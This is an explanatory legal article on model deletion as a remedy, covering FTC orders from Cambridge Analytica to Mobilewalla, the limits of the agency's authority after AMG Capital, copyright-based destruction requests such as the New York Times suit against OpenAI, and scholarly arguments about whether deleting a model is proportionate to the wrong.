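# Model deletion as a legal remedy: what legal scholars argue about ordering AI models destroyed

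## What a model deletion order requires and why its advocates want it

Model deletion is a legal remedy in which a court or agency orders a company to destroy a trained artificial intelligence model, not only the data used to train it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first used the remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica. It accused the company of harvesting Facebook users' personal information to target political and commercial advertising. Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) traces the remedy's later spread. The FTC included it in a series of later orders, Texas sought it in a biometric privacy case against Meta, and the New York Times asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that "incorporate Times Works". Much of the early commentary was favorable. Debate has since focused on who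 has the power to order deletion and when destroying a whole model goes too far.

### How a model keeps what it learned

Many successful recent models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for a given input. To train the network, the developer runs examples through it, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. A model trained this way to read handwritten digits ends up with weights that turn an image of a seven into the answer "seven", and it does not need to keep images of sevens for comparison.

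A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run, copy, license or sell the model without the training data. If a regulator only makes a company erase the data, the model still works as it did before. Removing one person's data from the model is also hard, because each training example adjusts a great many weights, and all the other examples adjust those same weights. Brandon LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement* (2023), compares the task to getting the butter back out of a cake. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer and one of the remedy's main advocates, similarly told the University of Washington School of Law in an interview that a large language model is "not a filing cabinet" from which someone can pull a document and shred it.

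Sometimes the data itself remains in the model's weights. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in which Google researchers got OpenAI's ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 distinct pieces of its training text word for word. Language models have reproduced names and addresses in this way.

The weights are also expensive to produce. Wilf-Townsend collects estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $78 million, and that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $191 million. An order to delete such a model would destroy what the company paid to build, even if the disputed data contributed little to it.

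### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. It trained face recognition software on its users' photos so that the app could group pictures by the people in them. According to the FTC, the company misled users about their control over this use and let them believe that deactivating an account would delete their photos, when it did not. The FTC's order came in May 2021, and later orders use similar language. Hutson and Ben Winters (2022), in the conference version of *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, reproduce the operative wording in their notes.

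The order required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It also required the company to delete its "Affected Work Product", a term that covered every algorithm or model it had built, "in whole or in part", with biometric information taken from the app's users. The second duty is wider than the first because it covers models trained on any user's face, including the faces of users who had kept their accounts.

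The words "in whole or in part" matter most. A model built from a million licensed photographs and a single picture from an Ever user would meet the definition as written. Everalbum would have got nowhere by showing that the one picture made no difference, since the clause has no test of contribution. (Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule and considers it the remedy's main flaw.)

Everalbum had ninety days from the issuance of the order to "delete or destroy" everything within the definition and to give the FTC a written statement, "sworn under penalty of perjury", confirming that it had done so. The company, not the agency, works out which of its models descend from the forbidden data and destroys them, so how well this works depends a good deal on the company's own records. LaLonde warns that a firm that hasn't documented where its training data came from is in trouble from the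 start. Without that documentation, the agency would also have little to check the sworn statement against.

The March 2022 order against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo has nearly identical clauses. The FTC charged that the companies had collected information about children through a weight-loss app without the parental notice and consent that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires. The companies could keep a child's data if they later obtained the parents' consent. They had ninety days to destroy any model developed even partly with personal information collected from children through the app, and to swear that they had done so.

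### The orders from 2019 onwards

Wilf-Townsend identifies ten FTC orders up to January 2025 that contain a model deletion term. The table also includes the Amazon Alexa order, which some commentators count with them.

| Order | Data at issue | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Facebook users' personal information | Any work product, "including any algorithms or equations", that came even partly from the data |
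| Everalbum, May 2021 | App users' photos | Models developed in whole or in part with users' biometric information |
| WW and Kurbo, March 2022 | Children's information from a weight-loss app | Models developed in whole or in part with that information |
| Ring, June 2023 | Customers' video recordings | Models developed from review and annotation of the recordings, unless deletion is "technically infeasible" |
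| Edmodo, June 2023 | Children's information from an education service | Models developed in whole or in part with that information |
| Amazon (Alexa), July 2023 | Children's voice recordings | No existing model; a limit on future training only |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Images of customers used in face recognition | Models and algorithms derived in whole or in part from the images |
| X-Mode, April 2024 | Location data | Any "model, algorithm or derived data" developed even partly with the data |
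| Avast, June 2024 | Web browsing data | Models, algorithms and software based on the data |
| Gravy Analytics, January 2025 | Location data | Much as in X-Mode |
| Mobilewalla, January 2025 | Location data | Much as in X-Mode |

Two rows depart from the pattern. Ring, the camera maker, got an exception for technical infeasibility. It is not obvious when that would apply, since deleting a file of weights is easy. The exception might cover a model built so deeply into other software that engineers cannot separate it, or one whose origins nobody recorded. In the Alexa case, the FTC charged Amazon with using children's voice recordings to improve its speech recognition and with deceiving parents about deleting them. The order barred Amazon from using recordings, once it had deleted them as the law required, "for the creation or improvement" of its models. But models already trained on children's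 voices stayed in service. Wilf-Townsend treats this as a different kind of remedy, which seems right, because it prevents future gains from the recordings without removing past ones.

The FTC has also declined to seek deletion when it could have. In January 2025, the month of the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla orders, it appears not to have sought deletion from the video game maker Cognosphere, although it alleged unlawful data collection in that case too.

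A March 2026 case suggests that the FTC may be growing less willing to seek model deletion. The agency alleged that the dating site OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to an outside company, contrary to its own privacy policy. The settlement terms the FTC announced forbid OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas to misrepresent their privacy practices, but do not require the deletion of data or models. The FTC did not accuse the company that received the photos, a face recognition firm called Clarifai, of anything. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the agency in April that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them.

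On the day the FTC announced that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took the remark as a sign that the remedy might fall out of use. One settlement and one remark are thin evidence of a policy, but they do depart from the position of the commissioners who championed deletion a few years earlier.

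### Taking away the gain

Within the FTC, the case for deletion began with dissents by Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner. In September 2019 the agency fined Google over data that YouTube had collected from children without their parents' consent. Chopra voted against the settlement, objecting that the fine was too small to punish Google and would not undo the added value of an algorithm "trained by ill-gotten data". Chopra had also dissented that summer from a settlement that did not make Facebook give up technology derived from misused data. Chopra later welcomed the Everalbum order as "an important course correction".

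In *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, Kopec and Batal (2021) hold as a general principle that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with them. The message "Not worth it" should be clear to companies tempted to train models on illicit data.

This is an argument about incentives. Most companies that gather data unlawfully want to build something with it, such as an advertising system, a product feature, or a security tool. A company that has to delete only the data keeps what it built. It may also have a head start on its next product, since an existing model can help train its successor, for instance by generating synthetic training images. A company that foresees this has a reason to collect the data first and settle later.

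A large enough fine would also remove that reason. Wilf-Townsend accepts this in principle but sees two practical difficulties. First, regulators struggle to put a price on a privacy harm and to estimate what fine would worry a company whose misconduct is tied to a lucrative business. Second, a company that pays a fine can keep running the model. With deletion, the regulator doesn't have to calculate a sum, because the company loses the model whatever it is worth. This is an advantage only to the extent that the model's value came from the violation. That is plausible for a face recognition tool that Everalbum trained on its users' photos, but much less so for a general-purpose model in which the disputed data is a tiny share of the training data.

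Private plaintiffs may have even more to gain from deletion than regulators do. Courts often refuse to put a dollar figure on a loss of privacy, and a plaintiff with no recognised harm may lack standing, the right to bring the case. Because deletion is meant to prevent future harm, a plaintiff who can reasonably argue that the defendant's model poses a continuing harm has something for the court to stop, even if nobody can value the harm already done.

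In *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2024) want enforcers to use model deletion widely. They presented the paper at the We Robot conference in September 2022, and the Georgetown Law Technology Review published it in 2024; Winters was then a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. They think a business that causes algorithmic harm should face losing "significant portions" of its AI work, including datasets and algorithms. Their opening examples are ordinary failings: a privacy policy that misleads users about whether their photos train a face recognition model, or an app that never gets verifiable consent from parents.

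Their deterrence argument covers mass data collection as a whole as well as the individual offender. Wilf-Townsend quotes the claim that deletion would "disincentivize wanton data extractionism" and reward "dataset accountability". The second effect may matter more in daily practice, because a firm that could lose its model over one tainted source has a strong reason to find out, before training, where each dataset came from and on what terms. Hutson and Winters add that deletion "levels the playing field for law enforcement". An agency facing a much richer company can seek a model's deletion without first proving how much the company earned from it.

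LaLonde sees a need for a less blunt remedy than total destruction now that developers draw training data from across the internet. On the deterrence view, though, bluntness is partly what makes deletion useful. Samuel Levine, as director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, spoke of reversing "structural incentives to maximize information collection and abuses", and a penalty that a firm can estimate and budget for will do little to reverse them. This is a good reply where the firm knew its data was unlawful or could easily have found out. It is weaker where a firm trained on a vast dataset containing some unlawful data that no reasonable check would have caught. Fear of deletion cannot make that firm avoid data it could not identify as unlawful, though it may make the firm train less.

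### The algorithmic shadow

Tiffany Li's *Algorithmic Destruction* (SMU Law Review, 2022) focuses on the people whose data is used to train models. Li's central idea is the "algorithmic shadow", the lasting imprint that training data leaves in a machine learning model. Privacy laws that let people have their data deleted apply only to the stored record, so a company can fully comply with a deletion request and still use what it learned from that person's data. Li concludes that a right to data deletion does not cure this kind of harm, and that privacy law needs a remedy that applies to the model.

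The imprint can do harm when the model repeats what it memorised, and also when the model is used to infer things about people. Wilf-Townsend, drawing on the work of the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman, describes models that predict what people might prefer to keep private, such as their health, sexual orientation, religion or politics. Such predictions can hurt people whose data the developer never had.

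Inference is perhaps the more serious harm, but the shadow metaphor describes it poorly. A model that guesses a stranger's illness is not reproducing any trace of the stranger's data, and it could still make such guesses after one person's imprint was removed. This harm is a better reason to delete the model than to give each person in the training data a claim to have it deleted.

Li wants deletion to be both a remedy for enforcers and an individual right. The FTC had already used the remedy, and Li called that use one of the agency's "most revolutionary calls" on AI. The individual right would be a "privacy right to be included in privacy laws", which people could assert without waiting for an agency to bring a case. No law had created such a right when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025.

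Li concedes that a right of this kind would add to companies' compliance burdens, though Li expects the added risk to make them more careful with data. Li also acknowledges that deletion could hurt small firms and discourage innovation. The worry about small firms is plausible, because a start-up may have only one model, while a large company that loses one has others and the money to train a replacement.

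The shadow argument and the deterrence argument support the same order for different reasons, and they would lead to different conclusions if engineers learned to remove the imprint and keep the model. Methods that attempt this without retraining from scratch are called machine unlearning. LaLonde hopes they will one day let firms answer individual requests without destroying anything, but describes the field as young and its assurances as probabilistic. Reliable unlearning would meet most of Li's concern about the person in the data but less of Chopra's and Slaughter's, because a company that could unlearn on demand would risk much less by collecting data unlawfully.

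### What the names imply

Li calls the remedy "algorithmic destruction", while FTC officials have preferred "algorithmic disgorgement". Other names in use are "model destruction", "model disgorgement" and "model deletion". Disgorgement is an old remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the profit attributable to the wrong, so the word suggests that destroying a model is the same remedy in a new setting. Wilf-Townsend avoids it for that reason. Courts limit disgorgement to the unjust gain and require a causal link between the gain and the wrong, and the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording requires neither. Deletion also differs from disgorgement because nobody receives what the company gives up.

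LaLonde uses "disgorgement" to mean removing the offending data and its effects from a model while keeping the model, and "destruction" to mean scrapping the model and starting over. But Li lists machine unlearning as another name for algorithmic destruction. A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "model disgorgement" alone whether the model survives.

The term "algorithm" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it is broader than "model" and can mean the training procedure, while the model is the result of training. These orders chiefly target the model, and a company that has destroyed it could often run the same procedure again on lawful data.

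Usage has been moving from "algorithmic disgorgement" to "model deletion". Hutson and Winters used the first term in their subtitle in 2022 and the second in 2024, and the FTC used "model deletion" when it announced the Avast settlement in February 2024. The choice of term matters legally because an agency that asks a court for disgorgement invites the court to apply the limits on that remedy, while an agency that asks for deletion needs another source of authority.

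## Whether an agency or court has the power to order deletion

When Wilf-Townsend surveyed US law in 2025, no statute or regulation dealt specifically with model deletion, and no court had ruled on it. Anyone who wants a model destroyed therefore has to rely on a law written for something else. The FTC relies on the 1914 FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The New York Times relies on a clause of the Copyright Act that lists printing plates and molds.

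The FTC can enforce the FTC Act by bringing a case before its own administrative law judge and issuing an order itself, or by suing in federal court. The FTC issued six of its ten deletion orders itself (Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, X-Mode, Avast, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla), and federal courts entered the other four (WW/Kurbo, Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid). Different provisions govern the two routes, and the Supreme Court's main recent ruling on the FTC's remedies concerns only the court route.

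### Section 5 and the FTC's own orders

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices and sets out the administrative procedure for enforcing the ban. The Commission files a complaint, a judge holds a hearing, and the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court of appeals. If the Commission wins, it may order the company to "cease and desist" from the practice. Those words don't clearly cover an order to destroy a model, so the case for deletion depends on how far beyond them the courts let the Commission go.

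Slaughter and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission may order any relief that is "reasonably tailored" to the violation, including model deletion, and they cite two cases. In *FTC v. Ruberoid* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the Commission need not confine an order to the "narrow lane" of past violations and may "close all roads to the prohibited goal". In *Telebrands v. FTC* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted that an order can cover more than the conduct found unlawful.

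Lawyers call such terms fencing-in relief. A company caught making false claims about one product, for example, may have to stop making similar claims about all its products. Both cases concern preventing repeat violations, and they support deletion where using the model would repeat or prolong the violation. They give less support to Slaughter's premise that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally, because taking away a past gain does not block any particular route to a future violation. Slaughter could reply that a company that keeps its gains will be tempted to offend again, but that reasoning would equally justify a fine, which the Commission can't impose through a cease-and-desist order.

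The Cambridge Analytica order is the best place to look for the Commission's own reasoning. The Commission issued it after ruling on the case, although Wilf-Townsend's notes label it a consent order, which would make it a settlement. According to Commissioner Noah Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), the company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the Commission took the alleged facts as true and granted an unopposed motion for summary decision. The bankruptcy trustee did not object, and the trustee's comments led only to small changes in the terms on company records. The confusion is understandable because the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, and the app developer Aleksandr Kogan did settle by consent, and their settlements also required them to destroy algorithms.

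The National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* calls a Commission opinion a "higher form of precedent" than a negotiated settlement. But this opinion contains very little about deletion. Phillips cited the cease-and-desist power and Supreme Court cases that let the Commission frame an order broadly enough to prevent "similarly illegal practices", then described the deletion term in one sentence. Nobody had asked why a power to stop deception extends to destroying "algorithms or equations", and Phillips did not address the question.

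The other nine orders were settlements. A company that settles gives up its chance to argue that the FTC lacked the power, and the parties can agree to terms that a court might not have imposed after a trial. Wilf-Townsend notes that the FTC enforces privacy law almost entirely through settlements, which has left very little case law on the limits of its authority. Joshua Goland's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) describes the FTC as acting under "broad authority" to order reasonably tailored relief. Citing Goland, Wilf-Townsend writes that the FTC has never had to name a specific source for that authority because no company has challenged it. The same phrase appears in Slaughter's article as a commissioner's description of the agency's own power, and no judge has yet applied it to a model.

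### Section 13(b) after AMG Capital

Section 13(b) of the Act lets the FTC ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge weighs the interests on each side and the public interest. Unlike an ordinary plaintiff, the FTC does not have to show that it suffered an injury money could not repair.

For decades the FTC also used section 13(b) to make companies pay back what they had gained. The Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding that a power to seek injunctions does not include retrospective monetary relief, such as restitution or the disgorgement of profits. The Court noted that Congress had expressly provided for penalties, refunds and other equitable relief in sections 5(l) and 19, typically after the Commission had completed its administrative procedure and issued a final order. If section 13(b) allowed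 the FTC to collect money, the agency could skip that procedure.

Wilf-Townsend argues that *AMG* does not bar model deletion because the remedy is neither monetary nor retrospective. The company pays nothing, and the order prevents it from using the model in the future. The Court said expressly that section 13(b) still covers forward-looking injunctions. On this view, "disgorgement" is the wrong word, and dropping it helps the FTC. In their 2022 conference draft, Hutson and Winters took the opposite position, that *AMG* rules out deletion under section 13(b), although they also stressed that the remedy is not monetary. They may have changed their minds, since Wilf-Townsend cites their published article in support of the view that *AMG* does not affect deletion.

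Advocates of deletion, however, have described it as a way of taking past gains. Chopra said the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In a speech in February 2021, two months before *AMG*, Slaughter presented deletion as the privacy version of monetary disgorgement, with the algorithms as the benefit to be given up. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser on AI, told CyberScoop in 2023 that deletion "actually goes for the money". A company resisting an order could quote all three to argue that the FTC is still collecting ill-gotten gains in the form of software.

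Wilf-Townsend's argument about the statute is still the stronger one. Many injunctions cost a company a great deal, and officials' reasons for liking a remedy don't change what an order does. But the FTC could not rely on the advocates' reasoning in court. It would have to explain what future harm the deletion prevents, and after *AMG* it can't just answer that the company would otherwise keep its profit. This is easy to explain if the model reveals private information or misidentifies shoppers as thieves, but much harder if the company collected the data unlawfully and the finished model does something harmless.

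The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica also permanently forbids the company from "receiving any benefit from" the Facebook data. This ban has the same purpose as disgorgement, but it is worded as a restriction on future conduct. A court might accept such wording under section 13(b), or might see it as a way around *AMG*.

After *AMG*, the FTC can still issue its own cease-and-desist orders, and under section 5(l) a court can grant "further equitable relief" against a company that violates a final order. Hutson and Winters regard section 5(l) as a possible basis for deletion. This process is slow because the FTC must first have a final order in place and the company must then violate it.

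Violations are easier to prove in children's privacy cases because COPPA and the FTC's rule under it set specific duties, such as getting verifiable consent from a parent. The government does not have to prove that anyone was deceived. Hutson and Winters think these clear obligations explain the FTC's success against WW and Kurbo. Courts can also impose civil penalties for a breach even if the company was not under an earlier order. But COPPA's deletion duties cover the child's personal information, with no mention of models. The law adds no separate power to destroy what the company built, and the FTC still relies on section 13(b) for an injunction.

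Margot Kaminski, a law professor, suspects that the loss of monetary remedies helps explain the rise of deletion orders. *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), her review for the online journal Jotwell, says that Chopra and Slaughter "may have been constructing a replacement enforcement tool as other tools were taken away". The dates support this only in part. Chopra was already dissenting over the issue in the summer of 2019, the Cambridge Analytica order came seventeen months before *AMG*, and the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, three months before the ruling. *AMG* therefore cannot explain where the remedy came from. It may explain why the FTC used the remedy much more often afterwards, but the spread of machine learning over the same years would have produced a similar pattern.

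If Kaminski is right, the history complicates Wilf-Townsend's defense of the remedy. A judge who believes the FTC adopted deletion to make up for a power it had lost will look harder at whether ordering deletion amounts to using that same power.

### Writing the remedy into law

The FTC considered putting the remedy into a regulation. In August 2022, it asked for comments on possible rules about commercial surveillance, including a remedy that "forbids companies from profiting from unlawful practices" involving automated systems. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, objected in its comment, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), that section 5 contains "no clear statement" giving the agency power over such large questions. The group was invoking the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides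 matters of vast economic and political significance.

TechFreedom objected to rules for the whole economy. An order against a single photo app is a much smaller use of power, so the doctrine is unlikely to apply to it. The objection would be stronger against an order to destroy one of the few large models that thousands of other businesses depend on.

In a 2022 draft, Hutson and Winters urge state and federal lawmakers to write deletion into statute "to insulate it from potential challenge", though they argue that consumer protection laws already support it implicitly and that state attorneys general can arguably seek it too. They would allow it as a remedy for enforcers, as an individual right of the kind Li proposes, or both, and would extend it to discrimination and intellectual property law. They also want to require companies to record where their data came from and which models used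 it. This requirement may be their most useful proposal, because the existing orders depend heavily on companies' own records.

After the Supreme Court limited the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to seek disgorgement in 2017 and 2020, Congress strengthened that power by statute. A similar amendment to section 13(b) that named model deletion as a remedy would end most of the argument over *AMG*.

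### Destruction under the Copyright Act

Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act already lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies as part of a final judgment. The court may also order the destruction of plates, molds, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced.

A model could fall within either part of this section. If it has memorized an article, its weights arguably contain a copy. If a user can get it to output the article, the model is arguably a means of reproducing it. Wilf-Townsend relies on the second reading and concludes that the section "plausibly permits" deletion where a model can generate copyrighted text. The fit is imperfect because a printing plate for a novel can only print that novel, while a language model can also translate, write software and do much else.

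Even where section 503(b) applies, the word "may" leaves the decision to the judge. Courts use the general test for permanent injunctions, which the Supreme Court set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money damages would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships between the parties favors an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

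A publisher that sells licenses to AI companies may struggle to show that money is inadequate, because it has already put a price on the use of its articles. It could reply that a chatbot that draws away its readers does damage no one can calculate. The hardships and the public interest depend largely on what the model is worth and to whom. Wilf-Townsend concludes that under both the Copyright Act and the FTC Act, the judge must in effect make a policy judgment.

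Several plaintiffs have asked courts to order models deleted. In a count quoted by Wilf-Townsend, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson found in February 2024 that four of sixteen complaints against generative AI companies explicitly requested the destruction of models. The best known is the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) cited that suit as one where the remedy would probably be disproportionate and "contrary to law". The 2025 article is more measured about whether courts have the power and focuses on whether they should use it.

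In September 2026 the Times's request was still far from a decision. On September 4, OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organizations each asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), they asked him to decide central questions of liability and fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, before any jury sits. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers the Times's case and four related ones. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists an order of August 6 that dismissed some of the claims.

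If OpenAI wins on fair use, the Times would largely lose its basis for asking the court to destroy the models, because the training would not be an infringement. If the Times wins, the court would still have to decide the remedy, and Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes a trial as possible. Section 503(b) allows destruction only as part of a final judgment, so the judge could not order it earlier.

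The two sides' figures show how they might argue about section 503(b). PPC Land reports that the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs. The publishers' figure bears mainly on whether the training was lawful, and OpenAI's on whether a model is really a means of reproducing articles. At 24 in 20 million, it would be a very poor one. The Times could answer that the section covers objects by which copies "may be reproduced", however rarely that happens. Chat logs also record only what users asked for and received, not how much text the weights contain.

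The federal government has also intervened in the argument over fair use. In a September 1 filing, the United States (2026) warned that misunderstanding the doctrine would hold back "creative and scientific progress" and damage American prosperity. It pointed to an OpenAI model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and to Anthropic's account of its Claude models speeding up protein design. The same concern would arise if a judge had to weigh the public interest in destroying a model. It would carry more weight then, because a company that loses on fair use might be able to pay damages and keep its model running.

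## Whether deletion is proportionate to the wrong

A judge or agency that can order deletion must still decide whether a particular wrong justifies destroying a particular model. The FTC's past orders offer little guidance because they use much the same "in whole or in part" wording for a photo app, a weight-loss service and a pharmacy chain. Daniel Wilf-Townsend and Christina Lee criticize that approach and want decision-makers to consider facts the wording leaves out, starting with what the company did wrong.

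### Making the model or using it

Most of the FTC's deletion orders followed complaints about how a company had obtained, kept or shared its data. In the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC instead accused the company of using a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) said this case matters because the alleged wrong was the unfair use of face recognition rather than unlawful data collection.

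Lee's article *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* was still awaiting publication in August 2026. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee argues that the FTC has been using "two distinct remedies that happen to share the same mechanics". One is data-based deletion, which responds to how the company made the model and aims to undo a wrongful profit. The other is use-based deletion, which responds to the harm the model's use causes and aims to keep a dangerous product off the market.

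Lee compares use-based deletion to a product recall. To recall a car or a toaster, a regulator has to show "a pattern of hazardous defect" that appears in normal or foreseeable use, but not that the maker meant harm or even behaved wrongly. Recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to, in the most serious cases, a halt to production and refunds. Many are voluntary, sometimes after prompting from the regulator. Lee thinks these options let regulators protect the public from mass harm without always taking away a useful tool.

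On this view, a face recognition model trained entirely on licensed photographs could still face deletion if its matches kept leading to false accusations against shoppers, because the share of unlawful data in its training would be irrelevant. The comparison is limited in the United States, where the FTC Act still requires an unfair or deceptive practice. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, expressly lets authorities order the "recall" and "withdrawal" of AI systems.

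The Rite Aid order fits the distinction badly. The alleged wrong was how the system was used, but the order covers models based on their origin, namely those "derived in whole or in part" from customers' images. If a supplier had trained the faulty system on other people's photographs, the deletion clause might not cover it, yet the clause would cover a harmless model later trained on the customers' images. An order written for the alleged wrong would have named the system that misidentified people.

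### How much of the model's value came from the data

Wilf-Townsend argues that if the wrong lay in making the model, the judge should start by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data, neither of which the FTC's "no bad bytes" rule requires.

Model deletion is also called "algorithmic disgorgement", but disgorgement is generally limited to what the defendant gained from the wrong. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of the law of restitution sets the usual amount at "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong". A court may not award profits that are "unduly remote" from the wrong, and the claimant must offer evidence for "at least a reasonable approximation" of the gain. Massachusetts's highest court described the goal as a sum that reflects the defendant's unjust enrichment "and no more".

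Wilf-Townsend tests the FTC's "no bad bytes" rule on Shakespeare. If it turned out that OpenAI had no right to use the complete works to train GPT-4, the rule would require it to destroy the whole model. The works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read), at a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 words. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would account for roughly one in eleven million.

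Some data is much more useful than other data, so a work's share of the training tokens doesn't measure its share of the model's value. Shakespeare's plays probably help a model quote them or comment on a student's essay about *Hamlet*. But without them the model would write software and translate documents about as well, and it would still know a good deal about the plays from commentary elsewhere in its training data. The small percentage therefore somewhat understates what the plays contribute, but their contribution is still small.

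Everalbum's specialised face recognition tool is the opposite case. The company appears to have misled nearly all its users, except those in a few jurisdictions. It added other datasets, but those were public and any competitor could have used them, so most of the tool's commercial value probably came from the users' photos. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion is reasonable on facts like these, and suspects that all the FTC's orders so far may have been defensible for similar reasons.

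Kaminski objects that asking where a model's value came from would lead to "valuation challenges" that could undo a central benefit of deletion, that nobody has to calculate a sum. Technical methods for valuing data show how hard valuation can be. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages how much a dataset improves the model when added to every possible combination of the other datasets. Calculating it exactly for ten datasets means evaluating 1,024 combinations, each of which could need its own training run. Approximations take less computation, but the two sides' experts could argue over them for a long time.

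Wilf-Townsend argues that a court rarely needs such precision. It can see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* accounts for very little of GPT-4's value without knowing what GPT-4 is worth. It also doesn't need exact figures for Cambridge Analytica, which seems to have built its targeting tools largely or entirely on Facebook users' data. Courts already accept reasonable approximations when they order disgorgement.

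This works for very large general models and for narrow ones, which may cover many commercial cases. Kaminski's objection is stronger for models in between. For example, a developer might take a lawful general model and fine-tune it (train it further) on unlawful medical records. The records are a tiny part of the training data, yet they may be the only reason a hospital would buy the product. Wilf-Townsend leaves such cases to the courts. One sensible answer would be to delete the fine-tuned version and let the company keep the original general model.

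Proportionality also depends on whose data a court counts. If a million writers each sued alone, each could show only a trivial contribution, and the developer would win every time on proportionality. Together, their work might account for much of the model's value. Wilf-Townsend recognises this problem and suggests that courts group such claims, for example in a class action. He also accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. The New York Times therefore has a better argument than the Shakespeare example suggests, provided it can rely on more than its own articles.

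### Fault and hardship

Wilf-Townsend argues that a court may order deletion even when it is disproportionate, if the company behaved badly enough or the model will keep doing serious harm. Courts have dealt with comparable disputes in property law for centuries.

If a landowner's building stands partly on a neighbour's land, the neighbour can ordinarily demand its removal. But courts usually let the building stand, and the builder pays for the strip of land, if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder did not know about the trespass. A similar rule, accession, covers movable goods. Varadarajan's *Improvement Doctrines* (2014) gives the example of a person who cuts down someone else's trees and makes a chair from the wood. If the person took the trees by honest mistake and the chair is worth far more than the wood, they can often keep the chair and pay for the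 wood.

Wilf-Townsend sees a rough parallel between buildings that cross a property line and an expensive model trained on data that other firms assembled. The argument against deletion is strong if the unlawful part was small and not especially valuable, the developer had no reason to doubt that it was lawful, retraining would cost a great deal, and the model will do the plaintiff little further harm. The last condition matters most. A wall a foot over the boundary does a fixed amount of damage, and a court can price the strip of land, but a model that reveals someone's medical history may reveal it again to another user, and that harm has no market price. Even in the building cases, judges start with a preference for removal because the defendant broke the law.

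A company that knowingly misused data gets much less sympathy. *Wrongful Improvers as a Guiding Principle for Application of the FTC's IP Deletion Requirement* (Elder, 2022) compares companies that build on misappropriated consumer data to people who knowingly improve someone else's property. Under the wrongful improver rule, the original owner takes the improved property however much value the wrongdoer added. Elder concludes from this rule that deletion should apply to every type of misappropriated data, not only biometric data such as face scans, and that the company should forfeit its copy of the model and all its intellectual property rights in it.

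Elder's rule explains why a deliberate violator shouldn't avoid a remedy by citing its own investment, but it is less convincing as a reason to destroy the model. The owner of stolen timber gets the chair made from it, whereas nobody gets the model after an FTC deletion order. And if a company took data from two million people, it is hard to say which of them owns the resulting model.

Courts would also need a way to tell knowing violators from careless or unlucky ones. Repeated violations are good evidence of knowledge. In the Alexa case, the FTC alleged that Amazon discovered several times over several years that it was failing to delete location information customers had asked it to delete, and failed to fix the problem each time. Yet the order did not require Amazon to delete its existing models, which suggests that the FTC has not been matching deletion to culpability.

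Legal uncertainty makes culpability harder to judge. Wilf-Townsend would be lenient with a developer that believed in good faith that its training was lawful, even if a court later ruled otherwise. But a developer may know that the law is unsettled and go ahead because the potential profit is large. Samuelson, Golden and Gergen, whose work on intellectual property remedies Wilf-Townsend cites, say the law can most usefully push people to negotiate for permission when they are aware of a specific and substantial risk of infringement. A large AI company with its own copyright lawyers looks more like these people than like the builder who misread a map.

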